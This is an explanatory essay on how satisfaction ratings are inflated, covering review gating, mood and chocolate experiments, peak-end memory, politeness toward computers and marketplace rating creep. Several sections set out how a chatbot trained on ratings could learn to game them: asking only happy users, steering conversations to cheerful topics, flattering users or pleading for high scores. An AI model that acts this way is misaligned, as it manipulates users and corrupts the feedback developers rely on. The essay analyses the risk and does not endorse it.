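**Asking after a success.** Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises app developers to ask when users are "most likely to feel satisfaction", for instance after finishing a level or task. Replit, which makes software for building apps, suggests asking after a win or a new high score. The formula applies to moments as well as to people. If a player would rate the game 5 after each of seven wins and 2 after each of three defeats, the average is 4.1, but a prompt that appears only after wins collects only 5s. A win may also lift the player's mood and so change the rating itself, which is a separate effect. Waiting until someone has finished a task is reasonable, because they have something to judge and aren't being interrupted. But failing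 at a task is an equally good occasion to ask for an opinion, and the advice mentions only success.

**Review gating** means asking customers for a private opinion first and sending only the happy ones to the public form. Superwall's *Boost your app's rating with remotely configurable review requests* recommends an "Enjoying the app?" screen that passes happy users to the store's rating prompt and everyone else to a feedback form. Pendo's *Launch an app store rating request for iOS and Android* suggests polling users and then inviting the happy ones to rate the app. In the example of the 100 users, a perfect gate produces a public average of 5.0. Unhappy users may benefit from sending private feedback instead of leaving a one-star review, because a support team can fix the problem. The company also keeps an accurate figure, and the inflated one reaches only outsiders and any manager or algorithm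 whose reward depends on it.

A company can skip people who have complained without asking them anything, since a support ticket or refund request already shows who is unhappy. Superwall lets its customers choose whom to prompt based on behaviour, and advises them to keep "one-star moments" away from the store.

The fourth tactic, choosing which scores to publish, works even when an outside body runs the survey. *Changes in Patient Experiences and Assessment of Gaming Among Large Clinician Practices* (Roberts, Song and colleagues, 2021) studied 301 American medical practices with at least 100 clinicians each. A third party surveyed their Medicare patients, so the practices could not pick the respondents. But the practices could decide each year whether the results would count towards a quality score that affected their pay, and had to include all eleven areas of the survey or none.

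In the first year, practices had to decide whether to opt in before seeing their results. In the highest-scoring fifth, 78.9% opted in, compared with 65.9% in the lowest-scoring fifth, a difference that chance could explain. Two years later, when practices knew their earlier results, the figures were 96.3% and 67.9%. This difference of 28.4 points has a wide margin of error (9.4 to 47.5) but is unlikely to be due to chance. An average over the practices that opted in would therefore have overstated how good patients' experience was. The same formula applies, with practices in place of people.

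Roberts and colleagues call this pattern consistent with gaming, though two-thirds of the weakest practices still opted in, perhaps because the effect on their pay was hard to predict. Making publication compulsory stops practices from opting out but may do little else. When Medicare required practices with 100 or more clinicians to publish their patient-experience scores, patients of practices just above that size reported no more improvement than patients of smaller ones. The estimated effect was −0.03 standard deviations (range −0.64 to 0.58), so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

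### How a system could learn to do the same

Suppose software decides when to show the rating prompt and is rewarded for the average rating it collects. It begins by prompting at random and recording what each user had been doing. It then fits a model to predict the rating from those records, and prompts when the predicted rating is high.

A new rating raises an average only if it is higher than that average. The system therefore does best to skip anyone it expects to rate below the current average, and this threshold rises as the average does. Requiring a minimum number of ratings keeps the system from asking only a few very satisfied users, but it can still meet the minimum by asking the users it expects to rate highest.

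This process can produce each of the tactics. Ratings are high after a completed task, so the system prompts users then. Users with an open complaint give low ratings, so it stops asking them. If a "yes" to "Did that solve it?" predicts a five better than anything else, a chatbot that can ask its own questions may learn to show the rating prompt only after a "yes", which is review gating. A system that also drafts the monthly summary, and gets approval for good news, could learn which scores to include.

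Developers already do much of the work of choosing whom to ask for ratings, and when, by hand. Superwall sells A/B tests for finding the moment and wording that bring in the most five-star ratings. RevenueCat's *How to hack your app store ratings* explains how to build a "rating happiness engine" that prompts users when they are most satisfied. Automating this would mainly add finer distinctions between users and remove human judgment from the process, including any unease a person might feel about those distinctions. Selective prompting also damages the system's own data, because a system that stops asking after failures collects few ratings that could show it is failing.

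### What the rules allow

Apple and Google both restrict rating prompts. In June 2017, Apple announced that it would stop apps from using prompts they had designed themselves (MacRumors, *iOS 11 Requires Developers to Use Apple's New In-App Ratings API*, 2017). Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, last updated in February 2026, keep that ban, forbid apps from requiring a rating to use a feature, and prohibit manipulating reviews. RevenueCat's *Don't prompt ratings during onboarding* reports that Apple has started to reject apps that ask new users for a rating during set-up. Some of these apps had gathered thousands of five-star ratings before users had done anything meaningful.

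Google goes further against gating by telling developers not to ask any question before or during the rating prompt, such as "Do you like the app?" But an app can often infer the answer from what the user has just done, and Google tells developers to "target the best possible moment". Limits on frequency may strengthen the incentive to ask when users are likely to be happy. Apple shows the prompt at most three times in 365 days to someone who hasn't yet rated the app on that device, and lets the developer choose when. Developers can also reset an app's summary rating when they release a new version, though Apple advises them to do so sparingly.

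In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which took effect in October 2024, bans fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. It also forbids businesses to use groundless legal threats or intimidation against critics, or to remove reviews from their websites for being negative. Courts can fine businesses that knowingly break the rule.

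None of these bans clearly covers selective asking. FTC staff say the rule does not specifically prohibit asking only customers a business believes are happy, but that doing so could violate the older and broader FTC Act. They say much the same about paying people to take down negative reviews and about using only the best reviews in advertising. The National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA) warns car dealers that requests made only to happy customers fall outside the rule's exemption for general appeals and could violate the rule itself. The two readings may be compatible. The exemption protects a business when a general appeal brings in, for example, a review by an employee who doesn't disclose the job. A dealer who asks only happy customers would lose that protection, but might break the rule only if such a review appeared.

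All these rules protect people who read reviews. The FTC's staff define a consumer review as one that someone submits to a website or platform that publishes it. That definition excludes a thumbs-up that goes only to a chatbot's developer and a questionnaire that a hotel chain uses to set bonuses. The app stores' rules on prompts also concern ratings in the store. A company that asks only its contented users for private feedback, and then trains a model on the answers, breaks none of these rules.

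## Mood before the question and the end of the experience

A clinic that gets an answer from every patient can still raise its average satisfaction score by improving patients' moods before they answer, or by changing which parts of their treatment they remember most. People in a good mood may take it as evidence that their life or their clinic is good. Whatever their current mood, people also tend to judge a past experience too much by its most intense moment and its end. A later questionnaire avoids much of the effect of mood, which usually passes within hours or days, but a skewed memory may last far longer.

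### Taking a mood as evidence

The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore ran the classic experiments on mood at the University of Illinois and published them in 1983 as *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. They suspected that people asked about their lives check how they feel, and mistake a feeling caused by something else for a reaction to their lives. If so, mood should affect their answers less once they notice what caused it.

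In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) describe their experiments on how mood affects people's ratings of their lives. In the first, they put 61 students in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some that the room had made others feel tense and depressed, told some that it had made others feel elated, and told a control group nothing. Each student then described a happy or sad event from their own life in detail and rated their life as a whole.

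Students who had described a sad event rated their lives lower, but the effect shrank when they could attribute their sadness to the room. It grew when they expected the room to elate them and felt sad anyway. This suggests that the sad feeling itself lowered the ratings. If the ratings had fallen only because describing a sad event brought other sad facts to mind, what students were told about the room should not have mattered. Among students who had described a happy event, what they were told about the room made no such difference.

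In the second experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town phoned 84 students, either on the first two sunny days after a long grey spell or several days into a period of rain. Students called on rainy days rated their lives as less satisfying than those called on sunny days, except when the interviewer had opened by asking, "By the way, how's the weather down there?"

These results suggested that a life satisfaction score was very easy to manipulate. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) reports a difference of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale between sunny and rainy days. He compares it with the gap of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed.

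### What larger samples found

Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, explains why an effect of that size is hard to believe. Describing a sad event can change life satisfaction through mood only if it first changes mood and the new mood then changes the answer, and the effect shrinks at each step. If the task lowers mood by one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ), and that drop lowers life satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, then the task should lower life satisfaction by 0.3. The early experiments typically reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, which is at least as large as the usual effect of such tasks on mood itself. They also averaged 11 people per group. Samples that small can reliably detect only huge effects, so published findings tend to be exaggerated.

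Yap and colleagues (2017) repeated the mood experiments nine times, with five to ten times as many people as the originals. Most of the effects were not statistically significant. The effect averaged around 0.15 standard deviations over the nine studies, less than a tenth of the original average.

The effect of weather also shrank in later studies. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared the life satisfaction of almost a million Americans with the weather on the day they answered, and found no systematic effect. In Australian data, Feddersen, Metcalfe and Wooden (2016), in *Subjective wellbeing*, report robust evidence that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction. Simonsohn describes the effect in the same data, about 90,000 answers, as basically zero. Both could be right, since a sample that large can detect a tiny effect.

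Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood, not the weather, and that the survey studies never measured mood. This objection has some force against the weather surveys, but less against Yap and colleagues, who tested the effect of mood on life satisfaction directly. Simonsohn points out that the 1983 difference came mainly from low scores on the rainy days, which followed several other rainy days, and that Lucas and Lawless found no larger effect when the weather was unusual for the season. Both points count against defending the 1983 result on the grounds that the first sunny day of spring lifts people more than the fiftieth of summer.

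Everyday mood seems to matter about as little. Lucas describes a study by Eid and Diener in which people's moods varied considerably over three months while their life satisfaction stayed fairly steady. The changes in satisfaction were only weakly related to mood. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency*, which surveyed people repeatedly in daily life, found a stronger link between current feelings and satisfaction. It acknowledges that its design can't establish a cause, and a good day could plausibly improve both.

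A credible estimate for the effect of a deliberate mood induction is about 0.15 standard deviations. Answers in the 1983 weather study and the Australian survey had standard deviations of 1.69 and 1.52, so the effect is roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Ordinary weather has almost no effect. This is reassuring for a national statistics office, whose interviewers reach people in many different moods, the effects of which mostly cancel out.

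Even a small effect of mood on reported satisfaction is a concern when somebody is rewarded for raising the score. A company that showed two versions of an app to 700 users each would have about a four in five chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Many companies have far more users and would detect much smaller differences. They could then keep whichever version put people in a better mood just before the question. A chatbot could do this by praising users, for example.

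A questionnaire's content can affect answers about life satisfaction more than the weather does. When Gallup asked Americans about politics immediately before asking about their lives, reported life satisfaction fell moderately. The economist Angus Deaton found this in a large sample, and Lucas treats it as a real exception to the pattern of small effects. Nobody has established whether the political questions worsened people's mood or changed what they were thinking about. A single question that turned respondents' attention back to their own lives removed the effect. A survey designer can therefore fix the problem easily, but one who wants a higher score could presumably remove the effect for one group and leave it in place for another.

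### Sweets on evaluation day

A passing mood may do little to shift people's ratings of their life satisfaction, because they already have so much to base them on. Lucas cites an argument that health and close relationships are on people's minds whether or not a survey mentions them. Someone rating a course or an app has less to draw on, so mood could affect the rating more.

Benjamin Jee and Robert Youmans tested this with chocolate. They chose large lecture classes with one professor and two discussion sections taught by the same assistant, and brought miniature chocolate bars on the day students filled in their evaluations (*Chocolates sweeten up student assessments*, The Daily Northwestern, 2007). *Surprise! Students Like Teachers That Give Them Candy* (Leigh, 2007) reports that the experiment covered 100 students in three psychology classes. Those who got chocolate gave an average rating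 of 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.85 from those who didn't.

The chocolate arrived when the course was over or nearly over, so it cannot have improved the teaching or taught anyone any psychology. If the quarter of a point is real, practically none of it reflects what the students got from the course. But 100 students is a small sample, and after what happened to the mood experiments, the exact figure deserves little trust. The same caution applies to some older experiments that *Weather Matters; Climate Doesn’t* mentions, in which finding a dime on a photocopier or receiving a chocolate bar raised people's reported wellbeing by more than the value of the gift could explain.

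Mood is not the only possible explanation. Students may feel they owe the instructor something in return. They may also form an opinion of an instructor who hands out sweets, and *Does Distributing Chocolate in Class Boost Instructor Course Ratings?* notes that this opinion could be good or bad. Jee told The Sundial in *Many people love chocolate, but could it change your mind* that some instructors bring treats to the last class, when students often complete their evaluations, and may benefit from it. He did not want to stop the practice, but he wanted evaluations to take place in a controlled setting.

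### Peaks, endings and length

Suppose a patient's pain during a procedure is 2 in the first minute, 5 in the second and 8 in the third, when the doctor stops. The total is 15. If the doctor instead continues for a fourth minute at a pain of 4, the total rises to 19.

Under the peak-end rule, the patient remembers the pain of a procedure as roughly the average of its worst moment and its last. That gives (8 + 8) / 2 = 8 for the shorter procedure and (8 + 4) / 2 = 6 for the longer one, so the patient will report less pain after the longer procedure despite having had more.

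The peak-end rule is a simplification, but the pattern behind it is well supported. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) pooled the existing studies and found that the combined effect of an experience's peak and end was large, held across the conditions examined, and was stronger than the effect of its length or beginning.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tested this on patients having a colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a flexible tube. At the time of the trial, most patients were awake or lightly sedated. Half of the 682 participants were randomly assigned to the ordinary procedure. For the other half, the doctor let the tip of the tube rest in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. Doctors opened the envelope with the patient's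 assignment only at the final stage, so it couldn't influence the rest of the procedure. Patients did not know which version they were getting. Every minute they moved a marker on a screen to show their current pain from 0 to 10, and once the drugs had worn off they rated the whole experience.

| | Ordinary ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain (0–10) | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes (0–10) | 2.5 | 1.7 |
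| Average pain (0–10) | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered total discomfort (0–10) | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Ranked it the worst of eight unpleasant experiences | 14.0% | 8.3% |
| Had another colonoscopy later | 48% | 53% |

The gentler ending improved people's memory of the procedure by about a tenth. The trial is less stark than the example of the four minutes, though. The extended procedure lasted less than a minute longer on average, and average pain multiplied by duration was about the same for both groups. The trial shows that a milder ending improves the memory without clearly reducing the pain, which is a weaker finding than people preferring more pain to less.

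Patients' remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with their average pain (0.56) than with their worst pain (0.44) or final pain (0.33). It hardly correlated with duration (0.10). In an earlier study of painful procedures, Redelmeier and Kahneman likewise found that patients did not remember long ones as particularly bad. Neglect of duration is enough to produce the odd result in the example, because the fourth minute also lowers the patient's average pain, from 5 to 4.75. Adding mildly bad time to a bad experience can therefore improve the memory of it.

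### Whether a better memory is a benefit

Redelmeier and colleagues give two reasons for improving a patient's memory of a colonoscopy: a bad memory is itself unpleasant, and memories affect what people do next. Colonoscopy can catch cancer early, but only in people willing to have the procedure. In the trial, 45% of patients who ranked the colonoscopy the worst of the eight experiences came back for another, compared with 64% of those who ranked it the least bad.

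There is only weak evidence that the gentler ending made patients more likely to return. Over a median of 5.3 years, 53% of the extended group and 48% of the others returned, a difference that chance could easily explain. After adjustment for the patient's history, the reason for the procedure and what the doctor found, the odds of returning were 41% higher in the extended group, with a range of 2% to 96%. Among patients who otherwise had little reason to return, 43% of the extended group and 32% of the others came back, while among the rest the two groups returned at almost the same rate. Not all patients needed a second colonoscopy, so even a clear rise in attendance would overstate the medical benefit.

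A hedonist would weigh the pain of the procedure and the unpleasantness of remembering it against any later illness the patient avoids. If the patient rarely thinks about their colonoscopy, the memory counts for little, and nearly all the benefit has to come from better health. Someone who thinks a life goes well when the person living it is satisfied may give the memory more weight, since people judge their lives by what they remember. But they would probably want that satisfaction to rest on an accurate picture of what happened, and the patients in the trial did not know that the ending was designed to change how they remembered the procedure.

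Making the end of a colonoscopy less unpleasant is easy to approve of, because patients' memory of the procedure makes them less likely to return for another, which would be good for them. A casino could use the same method by giving departing gamblers a small free win. They would remember the evening as better, report higher satisfaction, and come back to lose more money.

A service can also earn higher ratings for a pleasant experience while reducing people's total enjoyment of it. Suppose a theme park keeps queues short throughout a four-hour visit, and visitors' enjoyment is 7 in every hour, for a total of 28. If the park instead lets queues grow and puts its staff and money into one spectacular ride and the closing fireworks, hourly enjoyment is 3, 3, 9 and 8, for a total of 23. A visitor who rates the visit by averaging its best and last hours will give the even visit 7 and the uneven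 one 8.5. Managers paid according to visitor ratings would have reason to choose the uneven visit.

Asking people the next morning would not correct this, although it would remove the effect of a mood that the fireworks had created. Correcting it would require asking them during the day, as Redelmeier and colleagues did with their marker on a screen.

### A chat about hobbies

A conversation with a chatbot can improve someone's mood just before they give a rating. The best evidence on how long the improvement lasts comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Participants first completed a long set of questionnaires on topics including mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, and answered questions about their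 health, career or relationships. They then talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

Most participants discussed a personal problem. The researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups, varying whether the model's instructions emphasised safety, asked for concrete steps, and included personal information about the user. A ninth group, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. All nine groups repeated the questionnaires immediately afterwards and again two to three weeks later, when about 95% took part. The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items into one wellbeing score.

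Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower, relative to where they started, than people who had chatted about hobbies (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 (interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so there was no sign that either kind of conversation had done more good. These figures compare the two kinds of conversation, so they don't show that talking about a problem left people worse off than not talking at all. Luettgau and colleagues also write that the conversations gave people a temporary lift before wellbeing returned to roughly its starting level. The trial had no group that skipped the conversation, so it can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of taking part in a study.

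The advice changed what people said they had done. At the follow-up, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model had also offered suggestions. People who followed advice rated it as more helpful and gained more in wellbeing, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Participants also chose whether to follow the advice, so those who were ready to make a change may have been more likely both to take it and to feel better. Some may have reported both because they thought the researchers hoped they would.

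Giving the model personal information slightly raised both the share of people who followed its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, and their wellbeing at the follow-up, by 0.05, compared with advice that lacked it. People who got personalised advice still ended up no better off than the hobby group. The share of people whose depression or anxiety symptoms meaningfully worsened was similar in every group, at about 6–8%.

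Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to raise users' wellbeing scores at the end of each conversation. On these results, conversations about hobbies would earn a higher reward than conversations about problems. Training would therefore favour replies that moved users from problems to hobbies, such as a sympathetic sentence about a bad back followed by a question about the garden. Training on scores collected three weeks later would not favour changing the subject in this way.

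The effect may be weaker in practice. The people in the hobby group had agreed to talk about a hobby, but someone who asks about chest pain and gets a reply about tomatoes will probably be annoyed and give a lower score. The measure was also a long questionnaire, whereas a thumbs-up may depend more on whether the answer was useful. A chatbot would therefore gain most by changing the subject gently, or by giving some advice first and then ending on something cheerful. Ending cheerfully could be quite harmless. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend much the same to doctors, who still finish the examination first.

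Changing the subject arguably helped people a little, since they felt better for a while and, on average, there was no measurable harm later. For a hedonist that is a real gain, and the immediate score records it correctly, but the score isn't evidence of lasting improvement. The average also comes from single conversations, mostly about fairly minor problems, with an extra filter that removed potentially harmful replies. It is therefore weak evidence about people such as someone whose chest pain needs a doctor, for whom the unpleasant conversation matters most.

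Other kinds of conversation may do some lasting good. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, a wellbeing app, in a randomized trial at several universities. Students used it about three and a half days a week, and the researchers measured outcomes after two, four and six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but faster among students with the app. Their sense of belonging also rose, while the control group's stayed about level. These measures are also self-reported, but they track changes over weeks that a rating at the end of a single chat could easily miss.

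## When the system asks people to rate the system

Politeness bias leads people to rate something higher when the thing itself, or its owner, asks for the rating. Most people tell their hairdresser that the cut is lovely, whatever they tell their friends later. A chatbot that asks for a rating at the end of a conversation may get a higher one for the same reason. Politeness doesn't improve what is being rated, so any rise it causes in an average score is part of the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure.

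### Politeness and its neighbours

Social desirability, the wish to look good oneself, is easy to confuse with politeness. *Ok Google* found that people exaggerated their own good qualities more when they answered a questionnaire through a voice assistant than when they filled it in online. The questions were about the people answering, so they weren't exaggerating to spare the assistant's feelings.

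Acquiescence is a tendency to say yes whatever the question, so the same person can agree that an app is easy to use and, a page later, that it is confusing. People can also feel pressured by the consequences they expect from a rating. A passenger may give five stars for fear that the driver will lose work, and a patient may praise the only clinic in town for fear of losing her place there.

Different changes to a survey reveal acquiescence, pressure and politeness. Reversing the wording of half the questions exposes acquiescence. Pressure should fall when people know that nothing depends on their answer. To detect politeness, a researcher has to keep the questions the same and change who asks them.

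### The computer that praised itself

Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate the rule with their own book. If one of them phoned a reader to ask about it, the reader would probably say it was fine, but might be less kind to another caller. They held that people follow the same rule with machines. The classic test, first published in 1994, appears at length in Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*

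An experimenter told students that a computer would tutor them with facts chosen to suit what they already knew. The computer showed them 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and then gave them a 12-question test. Every student actually saw the same facts and questions, and was told they had got eight right. The computer praised its own teaching as it marked each answer, so it was obvious that a polite rating would be a favourable one. The screen showed no face, and the text never used the word "I".

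The students then judged how well 21 descriptions, such as "helpful" and "fair", fitted the tutoring and the marking. A third of them answered on the computer that had taught them, a third on an identical computer in another room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the same computer were the most positive, averaging 5.6 on the rating index, compared with 4.5 for those who used the other computer. Their answers also varied less, which Nass and colleagues took as a sign of white lies.

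Each group had only ten students, and the difference was about one and a half standard deviations. As with the early mood experiments, the true effect is probably smaller.

### Replications

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment from the original scripts with 132 young adults at a Dutch university, but left out the paper form. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or the other one. With a sample of that size, this result makes an effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely. One possible flaw is that people now expect computers to share data, so some may have been polite to both machines.

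Heyselaar suggests that people treat machines socially only while the machines are new. That would explain the result, but so would a chance finding in the 1990s, and one replication isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Experiments with more human-like machines have produced mixed results. In *Media Equation Revisited*, 63 people talked for ten minutes with Max, an animated character, and rated it higher when Max asked the questions than when they answered on paper. But the difference was statistically reliable on only one of four scales, competence. Students in Munich who had a short chat with a humanoid robot found it no more likeable when the robot asked than when a tablet did (3.05 against 3.09 out of 5).

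*Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022) provides the best evidence for the effect in a recent device. An Amazon Echo smart speaker asked 100 students 25 questions about university life. It then thanked them, apologized for possibly mishearing them, or told them their answers made no sense. Next, it asked them to rate it from 1 to 7 on questions like "How polite was I?" Finally, the students rated it again on a separate computer.

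| Echo's feedback | Friendliness, Echo asking | Friendliness, computer asking | Competence, Echo asking | Competence, computer asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanked the student | 5.35 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Apologized | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Blamed the student | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.72 | 4.69 |

Students rated the Echo as friendlier when they answered the Echo itself than when they answered a computer, even after the Echo had insulted them. Their ratings of its competence did not differ overall. Politeness could explain this, since calling somebody unfriendly is ruder than doubting their skill. However, every student answered the Echo first, aloud, and the computer second, in writing. They may have given lower friendliness ratings on the computer because they had had time to think, or because typing feels more private than speaking.

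None of these machines ran a large language model, so the experiments don't show whether people are polite when they rate today's chatbots. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that chatbots are new enough, and give strong enough social cues, for the effect to apply to them, but does not test this. EnterpriseAM's *Why we’re polite to an AI that doesn’t care* cites a December 2024 survey in which 70% of users said they were polite to chatbots. But typing "please" takes little effort, and doing so doesn't show that the same people would inflate a score. *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards other people.

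A small effect therefore seems more likely than one as large as the 1990s result. A company could test this cheaply by randomizing whether the chatbot or a neutral form asks for the rating at the end of each chat. With about 400 users in each group, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

### How a chatbot could encourage politeness

If people are polite to chatbots at all, a chatbot has several ways to make them more so.

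A warm persona may make people more polite when they rate a system, since politeness presumably depends on a sense that there is somebody to offend. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred more to an interviewer they believed to be human, and tried harder to engage or appease it, than to one they believed to be a computer. A human-sounding style can give people some sense that somebody is there. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, which repeated an earlier experiment, found that such a style still made a chatbot feel more like a social presence, although the effects were generally smaller than before.

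Warmth may also improve the conversation itself. In an experiment described in Scientific American, everyone used the same program, but people who expected a caring AI reported a better interaction than people who expected a malicious one. To learn how much of a warm chatbot's higher rating is politeness, researchers would have to compare the ratings people give when the chatbot asks with the ratings they give when someone else asks.

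Asking for a rating within the conversation could also affect the answer, because people can ignore a rating screen, but a question in the chat calls for a reply to whoever asked it. A chatbot that writes "I'm so glad we sorted that out! How did I do?" also gives its own verdict first, much as the computer tutor did.

A system that asks people to rate it can also respond to their answers. *Conversational, Longitudinal, Ecological Assessment (CLEA)* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that often endorsed what participants told it, although a neutral reply would have been better practice. If an interviewer welcomes praise but asks for reasons after criticism, giving an honest low score takes more effort. Similarly, Quartz's *Good luck leaving your Uber driver less than five stars* reports that Uber decided to make riders explain any rating below five.

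Training on users' ratings could produce such tactics without anyone designing them, as it produced the fond farewells of Meta's chatbot. A survey run by an independent party would remove much of the advantage, but not the effect of agreeing with users' opinions, which can please them no matter who asks for the rating.

### "Anything below a ten is a fail"

A chatbot could also tell users that it needs a good score. Workers whose bonuses depend on customer surveys already do this. For example, a mechanic might tell a customer that head office will email a questionnaire and that any score below ten counts as a fail.

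Suppose ten customers would honestly give scores of 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 5 and 3, an average of 7.4. After the mechanic's remark, everyone at 7 or above gives a 10 and the other two don't change their scores. The average rises to 8.8 although the repairs are the same. Head office also can no longer tell a delighted customer from one who thought the work was all right but slow.

The mechanic's remark is useful if the company really does treat an 8 as a failure, because a customer who means "good" by an 8 would otherwise be misunderstood. In that case, the fault lies with how the company reads the scale. But customers also learn from the remark that an honest 7 will hurt the person in front of them, and many will round up for that reason alone.

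A chatbot's plea for a high rating would work in the same way as an employee's, but it would be less justified. A low rating may lead developers to change the chatbot, but the chatbot has no bonus to lose. A user who gives it five stars to protect it from punishment is acting on a false belief.

### How marketplace ratings crept up

Raters may protect workers even when nobody pleads for a high rating. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online labour market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry, and rate them from 1 to 5 stars when each contract ends. Between early 2007 and May 2016, the average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and the share of contracts with a perfect score rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in the four other online marketplaces for which the paper had data.

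Ratings might have risen because the work got better. To find out, Filippas and colleagues looked for other evidence of what employers thought, which should have become more positive along with the star ratings if the work had improved.

For a time, the platform asked employers for a second, private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. Over several months in 2014 and 2015, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four stars or more, while hardly any employers did the reverse.

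Employers also wrote comments, so Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from the wording. They trained it on comments from a short period early in the data, then applied it to later ones. The predicted ratings rose, which suggests that the work did improve, but the actual ratings rose much more. Filippas and colleagues attribute over half of the increase across six years to employers rating more kindly. This may be an underestimate, because the comments could have become kinder as well. The shift is also visible without the model, since employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

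After ten months of collecting private ratings, the platform began to publish each worker's average, in batches that hid who had given which score. Workers could rarely tell whom to blame, so employers had little reason to fear revenge. Ratings still began to rise at once, though the tone of the written comments barely changed. Apparently employers didn't want to damage a worker's prospects, even anonymously. The platform made the change for everyone at the same time, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, but it suggests that the mechanic's remark would work on strangers too.

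Reluctance to do harm would explain why ratings are high, but not why they keep rising. To explain the rise, Filippas and colleagues point out that the harm a score does depends on what everyone else gets. A three-star rating that is harmless when the average is three becomes ruinous when the average is nearly five.

A simplified example shows how this pushes scores up. Suppose employers' honest opinions always average 3.5 stars. Each employer thinks a decent score is half a star above the current average, and compromises by giving a score midway between that and their honest opinion. If the average starts at 3.5, the next one is midway between 3.5 and 4.0, or 3.75. A decent score is now 4.25, so the average after that is 3.875, and it keeps climbing towards 4.0 even though the work hasn't changed. Scores also bunch together. Once the average is at 4.0, a worker who deserves a 2 gets 3.25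 and one who deserves a 5 gets 4.75, so the difference between them shrinks from 3 stars to 1.5.

On the real platform, many scores reached the top of the scale, where employers could not use them to tell contracts apart. In early 2007, two contracts chosen at random would both have had perfect scores about 11% of the time. By May 2016, the figure was 72%.

The ratings still carry some information, since a worker's profile averages many contracts and experienced employers can learn to read a 4.6 as a warning. But a first-time employer will probably read it as praise.

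## Raising satisfaction by lowering expectations

Inflated ratings also raise the next customer's expectations. An employer who reads a 4.6 rating as praise and gets mediocre work will be more disappointed than one who expected mediocre work. Lowering expectations should have the opposite effect, so a service might raise its satisfaction score by persuading people to expect less.

### Quality and surprise

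Marketing researchers call this the expectation-disconfirmation account. Satisfaction depends on how good something is and on how it compares with what the person expected. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, set out an influential version and found support for it in a field study of flu vaccination. If q is quality and e is expected quality, a simple formula is

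S = q + 0.5(q − e)

Suppose a person's satisfaction score is S = 1.5q − 0.5e, where q is the quality of a service and e is the quality they expected. A service of quality 6 then gets a score of 5 from someone who expected 8, and 6.5 from someone who expected 5. Raising quality by one point increases the score as much as lowering expectations by three points, so a manager who cares only about the score will lower expectations whenever doing so by three points costs less than improving quality by one.

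The account has held up fairly well for public services. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *A replication of “an experimental test of the expectancy-disconfirmation theory”*, repeated an American experiment in Hong Kong and Shenzhen and got similar results. But Van Ryzin (2004), in *Expectations, performance, and citizen satisfaction with urban services*, concluded from a survey of New Yorkers that city managers should encourage high expectations. One possible reason is that people partly see what they expect to see, which psychologists call assimilation. If assimilation adds k × e to the formula, a one-point rise in expectations changes satisfaction by k − 0.5, so lowering expectations raises satisfaction only when k is below 0.5.

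### Happiness in a gambling game

Disappointment is unpleasant, so part of the difference between a 5 and a 6.5 may be a real difference in how people feel. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* (Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues, 2014) measured such feelings from moment to moment. In a brain scanner, 26 people made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to rate their happiness. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but were no happier at the end.

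Their happiness depended on recent events. Leaving aside the sure amounts, each gamble contributed

a × expectation + b × (payoff − expectation)

where the expectation is the gamble's average payoff. Both weights were positive, and b was larger than a. A promising gamble therefore made people happier while they waited but reduced their happiness once they knew the result, and on balance high expectations lowered it. Winning nothing made people less happy if they could have won £2, and happier if they could have lost £2.

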